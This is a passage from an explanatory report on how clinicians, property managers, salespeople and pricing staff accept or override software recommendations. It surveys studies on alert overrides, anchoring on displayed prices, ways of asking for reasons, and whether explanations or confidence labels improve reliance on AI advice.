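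*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital with much the same list of override reasons overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. "Will monitor as recommended" and "Will adjust the dose as recommended" made up 60% of the reasons given. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients, where 650 of the 742 overrides came with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient.

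A user who rejects a price recommendation can easily give a promise as the reason, such as "Will review next week", because nobody can show at that moment that it is false. A reason that states a fact, such as "Lift broken until 14 March", is easier to check, and the next person can see from the date when the exception should end.

Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia suggest how such habits form (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*). One doctor said nobody had explained how to respond to alerts, "So you just choose something that makes sense". Another compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Some started reading alerts properly again after making a mistake, but they tended to go back to clicking automatically.

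Optional comments avoid some of this, but few people write them. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied an alert at NYU Langone Health that encouraged doctors to reduce diabetes medication for patients aged 75 and over. The alert appeared 66,634 times in six and a half years, and 82 of the 373 clinicians who saw it wrote a total of 764 comments. The randomised trial of the alert and several related tools had found no significant effect on prescribing.

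The comments were more informative than most coded reasons. In 125 of them, the clinician wrote that a colleague was managing the patient's diabetes, so the alert was reaching the wrong person. In another 89, the clinician was waiting for a test result or a later visit. One doctor wrote, "look at his glucose; these prompts are silly". The comments came from 82 people, so they can't show what the other 291 thought.

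### Default prescriptions and alerts based on machine learning

Clinical software can also preselect the recommended choice. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at 181 primary care practices in and around Pennsylvania. A machine-learning model identifies patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. If such a patient has no prescription for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, the software offers one as the default. A clinician who agrees clicks "Accept", but one who disagrees must first switch the order to "Do Not Order". Clinicians can also record that the patient declined, dismiss the prompt or postpone it for a day.

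Refusing takes one extra click, far less work than making a phone call or writing a paragraph. The researchers planned the trial assuming that the share of patients prescribed naloxone would rise from 12% to about 21%, and they expect results by mid-2027. A third of the practices see only the risk warning, so the researchers can also test whether the prompts have any effect beyond that of the warning.

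Listing a choice first is a weaker way to favour it. The NYU trial put metformin, the drug its guideline preferred, at the top of the medication list. The trial's full set of interventions had no measurable effect, so the list order evidently wasn't enough to overcome the doctors' other reasons for their choices.

Gellad's trial prompts clinicians to justify riskier opioid prescriptions in writing. A clinician who gives a reason doesn't see the prompt again for three months, but one who dismisses it without a reason sees it the next time the situation arises. Pricing software could easily copy this design, which rewards people for answering once.

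Machine learning may also reduce the number of alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested software called MedGuard on 438,596 prescriptions. It raised an alert for only 2.28% of them, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. That rate is much higher than for most rule-based alerts, but doctors could accept a recommendation by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, without changing the drug. The study also had no control group.

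*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that the MedAware system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that its alerts led to more changes in prescribing. In pricing software, reviewing a $4 change on every floor plan each morning uses up attention that a manager may need for a $150 change. Removing trivial recommendations may therefore improve her review more than any change to the rejection form.

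### What carries over to prices

Based on the antibiotic trial and the hard stop, users of pricing software will probably reject fewer recommendations if rejecting one takes more effort or exposes them to questions. The effect isn't guaranteed. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found that prompts in medical records clearly improved only 4 of 12 measures of patient safety, though prompts that required a justification did better than prompts that suggested alternatives.

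The value of reducing rejections depends on which ones are prevented. Suppose a manager rejects 20 of 100 recommendations, and 12 of those rejections are right. If requiring an explanation halves both right and wrong rejections, it prevents four mistakes and loses six useful corrections. If it deters her only when she has no good reason to reject, it could prevent all eight mistakes and lose no useful corrections. The opening calculation suggests a less favourable pattern, in which the manager gives up rejections with a small expected benefit, including many that are correct.

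The antibiotic researchers could tell the difference because medical guidelines had already established that patients with certain diagnoses shouldn't normally get antibiotics. Those guidelines are based on studies of many patients, done by people who don't sell the software. A recommended price comes from the vendor's forecast for one building or hotel on one date, and a manager has no outside authority to consult about whether $2,050 is right.

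Rent recommendations also differ in purpose from antibiotic guidelines, which broadly serve a goal that doctors and patients share. A recommended rent is meant to increase the owner's revenue at the tenant's expense. A vendor could therefore cite the antibiotic trial as evidence that compulsory explanations reduce overrides, but not that reducing overrides is desirable.

### Ways to ask for a reason

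The fairest starting point is to make rejecting recommendations as easy as accepting them. If the screen has a button to accept all recommendations, it can have another to keep all current prices, and it can let a manager tick five floor plans and reject their recommendations together. Her decisions would then depend more on her opinion of the prices than on how much work each choice takes. This doesn't ensure that she thinks carefully, though, and at the hotels in Garcia and colleagues' study, where old prices already stayed in place too long, an easy way to keep them all could make that problem worse.

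Reasons are still worth collecting, because they can reveal information the model lacks. The table compares how much time several methods would take the manager who rejects five recommendations a day, over 250 working days. It assumes three minutes for a written reason and ten seconds for a coded one.

| Method | Time per day | Time per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for every rejection | 15 minutes | 62.5 hours | Discourages small corrections |
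| Coded reason for every rejection | 50 seconds | 3.5 hours | People pick the first plausible code |
| Written reason afterwards, for one rejection in five | 3 minutes | 12.5 hours | People may forget why they decided |
| Written reason for one unusual price a day, accepted or rejected | 3 minutes | 12.5 hours | Misses repeated small mistakes |

Coded reasons work best as a list of five to eight facts, with room for an optional note. The list should include "I think the forecast is wrong" and "Owner's policy". RealPage's commentary rule left no obvious place for either. If the true reason isn't on the list, the manager has to choose a false one, and the vendor gets false information about the building.

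The list should also let people postpone a decision. The blood pressure alert had a "Remind me next visit" button, which doctors used for 15% of alerts. Only 10% of those who deferred did so more than once. A revenue manager who expects to hear on Thursday whether a conference is going ahead could choose "Ask me again on Thursday", which is more accurate than rejecting the price and quicker than explaining a rejection.

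If several rejections have the same cause, one explanation should cover all of them. A manager whose building is next to a construction site could enter the reason once, with an end date, instead of writing it for five floor plans every morning. Over a month of 21 working days, that one entry would replace 105 explanations. On the end date, the software would prompt the manager to confirm whether the noise has stopped.

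Asking managers to explain rejections afterwards removes the pressure of the deadline. Suppose prices take effect at 9:30 and a manager rejects five of the day's recommendations. In the afternoon, the software asks her to explain one of those rejections, chosen at random. She can't avoid the question by accepting a particular price, because she doesn't know which rejection the software will choose. She could still avoid it by accepting every price, so the software should sometimes ask about acceptances too.

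There is a good case for asking users to justify acceptances as well as rejections. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, endorses the advice that clinicians should be able to justify either decision on grounds other than that the system produced the recommendation, and should record the justification. In pricing, doing this for every acceptance would waste a lot of time, since most recommendations are routine. A hotel could instead ask for a reason whenever the final price differs from the current one by more than 10%. A manager who accepts a jump from $200 to $260 would then have to give a reason, as would one who sets $260 against the software's advice.

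Stanford Hospital used a form of this kind with software that predicts which patients are about to get worse. According to *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (2025), when an alert appeared, doctors and nurses met and recorded the likely cause and their decision. The options included "new orders" and "continue to monitor", so a team that changed nothing still filled in the form. Staff wrote 778 entries under "Other", and the researchers tested whether ChatGPT could sort them into themes. A hotel group with thousands of override notes could try the same, as long as somebody reads a sample to check the sorting.

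### Who reads the reason and who gets a call

A manager's reasons for rejecting a price should go first to someone at her own company who can change the settings or correct the data. That person can pass on whatever the vendor needs to fix the model. If the vendor's staff read every reason as it arrives, as RealPage's advisors did, the manager has to justify herself to a company that has an interest in her accepting the price.

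Somebody also has to act on what they read. NYU's alert kept the same triggers, wording and recommendations from 2016 to 2023, while clinicians kept pointing out that another doctor was responsible for the patient. Leaving the alert unchanged made sense during the trial, which tested a fixed design, but the trial lasted only 18 months. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital that changed or removed few alerts and considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, whether or not it helped anyone.

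Reviewing overrides can reveal faults in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that told doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. It appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Making that alert harder to override would have delayed doctors without making the lists more accurate. Similarly, if a manager rejects the recommendation for the same floor plan for three weeks, the software may have the wrong number of bedrooms on record or be comparing the building with much newer ones.

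A superior should review a decision only when the stakes justify it, and the same rule should apply to acceptances and rejections. A landlord might send any rent more than 10% away from the current one to the regional manager, whether the software or the property manager proposed it. If only rejections were sent up, property managers could easily avoid review by accepting the recommendation.

The manager's price can usually take effect while she and her supervisor discuss it. If she lists an apartment at $2,000 instead of $2,050 and her supervisor persuades her to raise it by the afternoon, the owner loses at most $600, and only if someone signs a twelve-month lease in the meantime. Blocking her price can also do harm, as the hospital stop did to patients who needed the drug. Blocking makes more sense when a mistake would be large and hard to reverse, for instance if she enters $200 instead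 of $2,000.

### Signs that the rejection path isn't working

Copied text is easy to detect. If 200 rejections contain only six different explanations, the written reasons are no more informative than a list of six codes and take much longer to write. Users may be copying honestly, since the same reason, such as construction next door, can apply to many rejections, but the repetition means that the software prompts them for the same information too often.

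If one code accounts for most rejections, someone should check a sample of them against the facts, as Slight and colleagues did with the promised monitoring. For example, a reviewer could take 20 rejections that cite a local event and look up whether there was one. If 18 of the events were real, the hotel probably needs a better events calendar in its software. If only five were, staff are choosing that code because it gets them past the screen.

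Frequent use of "Other" suggests that the list lacks managers' actual reasons. A few notes or a short conversation with them will usually show what to add.

The timing of rejections can show whether friction is keeping managers from rejecting recommendations. If a manager rejects 30% of recommendations on quiet mornings but 5% on the first of the month, when tenants are moving in and out, the drop is probably due to the manager's workload rather than more accurate recommendations. A similar drop in the last ten minutes before a deadline suggests that people run out of time to reject recommendations.

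Managers may also accept a recommended price and then offset it with a discount elsewhere. For example, a landlord's managers could accept most recommended rents of $2,050 but offer new tenants a free month, which lowers the average rent over a twelve-month lease to about $1,879. If free months become more common after the company makes rejections harder, the managers still disagree with the rents but have stopped recording their disagreement in the pricing software.

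## How the displayed price pulls the reviewer's judgment

A property manager thinks a one-bedroom apartment should rent for $1,900. The software recommends $2,060, and after some thought she sets $2,012. The recommendation raised the rent by $112, even though nobody hurried her and typing $1,900 would have taken no more work.

A simple formula describes what she did:

final price = *w* × recommendation + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

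The weight *w* is 0 if she ignores the recommendation and 1 if she copies it. With a weight of 0.7, the price is 0.7 × $2,060 + 0.3 × $1,900 = $2,012. That is 2.3% below the recommendation, so a 1% tolerance like RealPage's counts it as a rejection. The $48 spread is less than half of the $112 by which the display raised her price. If she used the same weight every day and her own figure always differed from the recommendation by $70 or more, her acceptance rate would be zero, even though the software had more influence on the rents than she did.

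Anchoring is one possible reason for the shift, and psychologists have proposed two main explanations of it. The manager may start from $2,060, work down, and stop too early, at the first rent that seems plausible. Or the high number may make her think of the new kitchen rather than the noisy road. Neither explanation requires the number to be accurate, so a typo could have a similar effect.

The final price doesn't reveal the weight. A manager would also arrive at $2,012 if her own estimate was $1,964 and she gave the recommendation a weight of 0.5, or if her estimate was $2,012 and she ignored the software.

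### When following the number is correct

Moving towards a good forecast is sensible. Suppose the manager's estimates and the recommendations are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives the recommendation a weight of

*w* = *m*² / (*m*² + *r*²)

where *m* is the typical size (standard deviation) of the manager's errors and *r* is that of the software's. If hers are $90 and the software's are $60, the best weight is 0.69, and her $2,012 is almost exactly right. If the figures are the other way round, the best weight is 0.31 and she should have set about $1,949. The same $112 shift could therefore be good judgment or more than twice as large as it should be.

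The formula assumes that the recommendation isn't systematically too high. If RealPage's guardrails favoured increases, as the Justice Department alleges, a landlord should have adjusted the recommended price downward before giving it any weight.

The two sets of errors may also overlap, for instance because the manager and the software both rely on the same competitor's asking rent. She may then take their agreement as confirmation when it is one piece of evidence counted twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this "correlation neglect" in a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation. Overlap makes the less accurate estimate less useful. If the manager's typical error is $90, the software's is $60, and the correlation between their errors is two-thirds, her estimate adds nothing, and she would do best to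 copy the recommendation.

The best weight to give the recommendation also varies by apartment. Suppose the manager would have priced two apartments at $1,900, and the software recommends $2,060 for both. She knows of nothing unusual about the first, and $2,060 is the right price for it. She knows that the heating in the second often fails, and $1,900 is the right price for that one. If she gives the recommendation a weight of 0.7 both times, she prices both apartments at $2,012, which is $48 too low for the first and $112 too high for the second.

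Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in view. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they had none, which made their prediction errors 20% to 61% larger. Participants didn't set prices, but the result suggests that a manager can give the algorithm a reasonable weight on average and still rely on it too much or too little in particular cases.

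### Salespeople with a recommended price in view

The best field experiment on displaying a price took place at an American company that cuts and sells aluminium and steel. It has no price list, so its salespeople decide what to charge for each order. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) used about 140,000 past decisions to build a separate model of each of the 17 salespeople. Each model recommended roughly what that salesperson would normally charge.

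The experiment lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes containing 4,142 separately priced products. For every quote, the salesperson first entered a price without knowing whether a recommendation would follow. The salesperson then received an email asking them to confirm or edit the price. In a randomly chosen 58% of quotes, the email also showed the model's price.

Salespeople moved towards the model's price for 19.5% of products when they could see it, and for 14.1% when they couldn't. The display therefore added about 5 percentage points, and most of the movement would have happened without it because the email made people look at their prices again. Without the comparison group, the company could easily have credited the recommendation with nearly four times its actual effect.

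Even this modest shift raised average gross profit per product, from $94.16 without the recommendation to $105.11 with it, mainly because customers accepted more quotes. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer describe the salespeople as anchored to the model's prices, but the results would look the same if the salespeople had compared the two prices and recognised the better one.

Some salespeople saw the model's price and deliberately moved in the opposite direction. They did this for 101 products, and customers accepted 56% of those prices. When salespeople in the comparison group moved away from a model price they couldn't see, customers accepted 34%. The difference suggests that salespeople who deliberately went against the model often knew something about the customer, but it doesn't measure the effect of displaying the price, because they chose when to go against it.

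At a grocery distributor, the weight salespeople gave the software's recommendation seems to have depended on whether it was for a price increase or a cut. Elmaghraby, Jank and colleagues analysed 207,942 of the distributor's pricing decisions in *Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions* (2015). They found that salespeople first decided whether to change a price and then by how much. The salespeople left the price unchanged 56% of the time and did not blindly adopt the recommended change.

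The study's online appendix doesn't define its abbreviated variables, but two of them appear to be recommended price increases and recommended cuts. If so, when salespeople changed a price, each extra dollar of recommended cut was associated with a cut of about 96 cents, while each extra dollar of recommended increase was associated with an increase of only 15 cents, after adjusting for changes in the distributor's costs. The difference may arise because salespeople have to defend an increase to a customer. The hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study, who didn't negotiate each price this way, responded almost equally in both directions.

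The grocery data come from ordinary business, without a randomly chosen group that saw no recommendation. The software and the salespeople may have been reacting to the same events, so the display probably doesn't account for all of the 96 cents. Still, a company that estimates one average weight for price increases and cuts together could miss a large difference between them.

### Sellers in laboratory markets

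In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (2025), Hunold and Werner put 162 participants into markets of three sellers. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10, and the lowest price won all the customers. A third of the participants saw no recommendation. The others saw a recommended price each round and knew that their two competitors saw the same one. When the recommendation was one unit higher, participants set prices 0.20 to 0.57 units higher, depending on the algorithm and the statistical method.

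These figures can't be attributed to anchoring alone. The algorithms based their recommendations on the sellers' earlier prices, which also influenced what the sellers did next. A seller who saw a recommendation of 10 also had reason to expect higher prices from competitors who saw the same number. Landlords who know that their neighbours use the same software could reason similarly.

The most common choice was to copy the recommendation exactly. An average weight of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way toward the recommendation, or from 40% of people copying it and 60% ignoring it. A landlord should find out which is happening before changing the screen. A different display might help if all the managers are averaging, but if two out of five copy every recommendation, talking to those two first would make more sense.

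The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* used a stronger display. When participants chose to receive recommendations, the software filled in the suggested price, and they had to replace it to charge something else. They followed a recommendation of 4, the most profitable price if both sellers charged it, between 50% and 79% of the time. Those who went lower cut the price by 2.21 on average, so prefilling the price didn't keep them near it. They had a strong reason to charge less, since the cheaper of the two sellers won every customer.

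In the first game, the market price in the opening round was 0.92 higher when recommendations were available than when they weren't. By the fifth game, the difference was 0.16 and no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed because people without an algorithm had learned to start higher, at about 3.1 instead of 2.4. Opening prices in the recommendation group barely changed, so there is no sign that its members had learned to resist the recommended price.

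### Separating anchoring from justified agreement

A manager's rents may rise with the software's recommendations because both respond to a rush of enquiries, not because the displayed number influences her. A designer can rule this out by varying the displayed number at random. Suppose a landlord gives its managers the same past cases in a training exercise, and a random half see a recommendation of $2,040 for an apartment while the other half see $2,080. Since the apartment is the same, only the displayed number can explain a difference between the two groups' average answers. If the averages differ by $28, the weight on the recommendation is 28/40, or 0.7.

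*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar design. Participants decided how much to produce in each of 25 periods. The researchers secretly lowered one group's advice by 8.25 units to encourage collusion. Other groups received unshifted advice or none.

A hidden shift in the number shows that it changed people's decisions, but not that they gave it too much weight. A manager with good reason to trust the software should follow the altered number too, since she can't know it was altered. The landlord could therefore tell some managers that the software picked the number at random. If their answers still differ by $10, that part of the effect is anchoring, because they know the number contains no information about the apartment.

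Another approach is to check whether the display improves the answers. This is fairly easy for a demand forecast, since the hotel eventually learns how many guests booked, but harder for a price. An apartment that rented in three days at $2,012 might also have rented at $2,060, and the landlord has no record of what would have happened.

Past cases are also safer to experiment on than live ones. If the landlord displayed $2,080 instead of $2,060 for a real apartment, a manager who gives the displayed price a weight of 0.7 would set the rent $14 higher, and the tenant would pay $168 more over a year because of the experiment.

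### Asking for the manager's price first

A screen can hide the recommendation until the manager has entered her own price. If she enters $1,900, sees $2,060 and settles on $2,012, the software can directly calculate the weight she gave the recommendation as 112/160, or 0.7. This calculation is unreliable when the two prices are close. If they differ by $5 and she rounds to the nearest $5, the calculated weight can only be 0 or 1.

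There is less evidence that entering a price before seeing the recommendation reduces anchoring. At the metals company, both groups entered their own price first, so the experiment couldn't test this. It did suggest that people may defend a price once they have entered it. One salesperson expected to ignore the recommendations because "I had already put a lot of thought into pricing the quote". Salespeople were also less likely to move their prices towards the model's after a day when customers had accepted many of their quotes, which looks more like overconfidence than better information.

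Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar problem in fact-checking, where people responded too little to AI predictions, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgment. If the software asked managers for their own price before showing the recommendation, they might therefore give the recommendation too little weight instead of too much.

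The manager's own price may not stay independent of the software either. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment on predicting risk in which people working without advice predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, while the algorithm never did. Among participants who made a prediction and could update it after seeing the algorithm's, the share was 2.2%, because they learned not to give that answer. The metals company saw no such drift in eight days, but a manager who has used the same software for two years may have absorbed many of its assumptions about the market.

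Entering prices also takes time. At 20 seconds each, entering prices for twelve floor plans would take four minutes, while entering a hotel's 1,500 daily prices would take more than eight hours. A hotel could instead ask reviewers to enter ten prices a week. Some people will type in the current price to get past the screen, so if the first estimates nearly always match it, they aren't worth collecting.

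A designer can instead show the recommendation and ask the manager how much to adjust it for information the software lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that this question produces more accurate forecasts than asking for a full forecast, because human judgments contain random error. A manager who estimates the full rent can misjudge the effects of the location, the season and the failing heating, but if she is asked only how much to deduct for the heating, she can misjudge only that deduction.

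In their third experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. Prediction errors fell by 34%. In the example of the two apartments, the manager would make no adjustment for the ordinary one and enter perhaps −$150 for the cold one. The rents would then be $2,060 and $1,910, much closer to the right prices than $2,012 for both.

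RealPage follows the same logic when it requires an override to be based on something the model can't account for. But the method works only if the recommended price is a good starting point and the software is designed to achieve what the user wants. If the software prices every apartment in the building $100 too high, a manager who adjusts only for broken heating will leave the error in place.

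### Ranges, earlier prices and hidden recommendations

Instead of $2,060, the screen could show a range of $2,000 to $2,120. This is more honest if the forecast can't distinguish between those rents, and a manager who thinks $1,900 is right may feel less need to move all the way to $2,060. But the range is still centred on $2,060, and a supervisor might treat the top of it as a target. Neither the experiment at the metals company nor the two laboratory pricing studies tested a range, so its effect on the final price is uncertain. If the vendor counted every rent in the range as an acceptance, the acceptance rate would rise even if the rents didn't change.

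Yesterday's price helps a manager see how large a change is, but it can also anchor her own estimate. Suppose the rent is $2,000, the software recommends 3% more than the current rent every day, and the manager always gives the recommendation a weight of 0.7 and her own estimate a weight of 0.3. If her estimate stays at $1,900, the rent levels off at about $2,043, because her estimate lowers the result more as the gap grows. If she uses yesterday's rent as her estimate, the rent keeps rising by 2.1% a day and reaches $2,219 after five days. Showing the rent from three months ago as well would make a series of small increases easier to notice.

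Zara's experience suggests that a number has more influence when people have something to compare it with. According to *Believing in Analytics*, the company's pricing managers had long paid more attention to how quickly stock would run out than to revenue. Zara began showing them the revenue measure that its software was maximising, with no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. It later added a reference point for that measure, and the two changes together raised adherence among franchise managers by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Revenue also rose, which matters because higher adherence alone would not have shown that the new screen led to better prices.

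Hiding the recommendation for a random sample of cases shows most clearly what people do without it, but this can be expensive if the recommendations are good. The metals company withheld them for 1,729 products and gave up about $19,000 in profit over eight days, or $10.95 per product. A manager who sees only half the recommendations may also give those more weight than usual, since *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* found that participants responded more strongly to advice when they received it less often.

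There is little reason to hide recommendations routinely to protect people's judgment. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, the best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and showed people its full prediction for the others. Hiding a small sample of recommendations is enough to measure the effect of showing them. A landlord with twelve floor plans could hide one daily recommendation in 20 at random. Over 250 working days, this would yield about 150 prices that the manager set without seeing that day's recommendation. These prices wouldn't be fully independent of the software, because the manager would still know yesterday's rent.

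## Explanations and confidence displays

A manager who sees a recommended rent of $2,060 may also see a reason for it, such as rising demand for one-bedroom apartments, or a label giving the software's confidence as 90%. This information could help her tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it could also just make her more willing to accept both.

Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow a recommendation that is right and depart from one that is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) say that trust is a poor guide to this, because someone can trust a system highly without being able to spot its mistakes.

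The acceptance rate is a poor guide too. The table shows a manager's decisions on 100 recommendations before and after the vendor adds explanations.

| | 70 right recommendations | 30 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 56 before, 60 after | 6 before, 18 after |
| Rejected | 14 before, 10 after | 24 before, 12 after |

The manager's acceptance rate rises from 62% to 78%, but her good decisions (right recommendations accepted plus wrong ones rejected) fall from 80 to 72. Even these totals can overstate how well she did, because rejecting a rent that is $50 too high counts as a good decision even if she then sets one that is $150 too low.

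Decisions can also improve without better judgment. If the explanations had made her accept ten percentage points more of both the good and the bad recommendations, she would have gained seven good decisions and lost three. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates two losses, one from following advice too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. A company that only wants people to follow advice more often could get the same gain by automating. If a data feed breaks, reviewers who have only become more accepting will let the bad prices through.

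### Research from 2020 to 2024

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested the early hope that people who saw an AI's reasons would notice when the reasons were bad. The study had about 100 people in each condition. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. The AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%. The highlights improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. The same happened with questions from a law school admission test, but not with book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes by themselves.

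In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think for themselves, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. People tended to do better with designs they liked less and trusted less, so a landlord who chooses a screen by asking managers which one they prefer could pick the wrong one.

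*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposed that explanations had so often failed to reduce overreliance because people weigh the benefit of checking an answer against the effort. If an explanation takes as long to check as the original problem, people have no more reason to check than before. Explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. A list of 40 weighted demand variables does little to help a property manager check a recommendation, but she might need only a minute to confirm that five similar apartments leased last week.

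*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro's team discusses, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. People working with the AI scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. The team suggests that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, the same explanation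 could be more useful to a manager who has run a building for ten years than to one who arrived last month.

### Following more without catching more mistakes

In the closest recent experiment to a pricing screen, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them had bought or evaluated used cars, but none were dealers. Everyone saw each car's photos, its specifications and the AI's verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photos and the specifications, and some saw both. Three car experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

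| Shown with the AI's verdict | Followed it when right | Overrode it when wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who saw more information got more answers right because they followed an AI that was usually right. They didn't get better at catching its mistakes. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the change in behaviour between the first row and the last would have lowered accuracy.

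The explanations had a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but the small drop in mistakes caught could be due to chance. The separate verdicts did not significantly improve accuracy, and they clearly reduced the share of mistakes people caught.

That harm came from cases where the two verdicts agreed. Showing the agreement cut the share of mistakes people caught from 37.5% to 25%, although the AI was no more accurate on those cars. When the verdicts disagreed, showing the conflict changed nothing. The same AI model had produced both verdicts, so their agreement was weak confirmation. A pricing screen could mislead in the same way by showing that both the demand forecast and competitors' rents support an increase, when a single trade fair has raised both.

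The 25% figure is based on only eight cars that the AI misjudged, and participants never learned whether they had been right. A revenue manager who sees how rooms sell might learn to treat disagreement as a warning, if it does predict mistakes.

A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. We would expect this if explanations mostly make people follow an AI that is better than they are. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with the AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The link with explanations is exploratory, since experiments that included them may have differed in other ways.

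Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. Cognitive forcing and second opinions helped. The usual kinds of explanation, which give similar examples or highlight important features, had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may understate how much an explanation can help an experienced manager.

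Some people don't want an explanation. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students played hosts of short-term rentals. They set a price, received a recommendation from a human or an AI, and could then ask for the reasons. Only half asked, and fewer did so when the adviser was an AI. Many who asked kept their original price. The study's abstract, *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation*, reports that asking had only a limited effect on whether people followed the advice.

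Students were also less willing to accept advice to lower their price than advice to raise it, although every recommendation would have increased their expected revenue. The experiment could therefore measure how often people reject good advice, but not whether an explanation would have led them to accept a bad price.

### Does showing confidence help?

A manager could use confidence labels to decide which prices to review. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, though, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Similarly, if the software has low confidence in a hotel room's price ten months ahead, the manager is probably unsure too. A label is more useful when the uncertainty comes from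 something she can find out, such as whether a conference is going ahead.

More detailed uncertainty displays aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the marks instead of checking the answer themselves.

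Reviewers' own confidence also affects whether they accept a recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for who was right. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also found that more confident participants accepted fewer suggestions, while explanations made no detectable difference. These experiments had only 27 and 16 participants, but they suggest that a manager who is sure of a wrong price won't change it just because the software displays 90% confidence.

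### Zara's clearance prices

The fullest evidence from real pricing decisions comes from Zara, where managers often rejected the software's recommendations even though they could see its revenue forecast for any price they tried. Zara clears each season's stock in a sale lasting about 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country decides the markdowns for hundreds of product groups, usually every week.

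Before Zara had the software, managers cut a price if the remaining stock would outlast the sale. The software is designed to maximise revenue instead, which can mean leaving stock unsold. If 100 shirts would all sell at €15, but only 80 would sell at €20, the higher price brings in €1,600 instead of €1,500. A manager who dislikes leftover stock would still choose €15.

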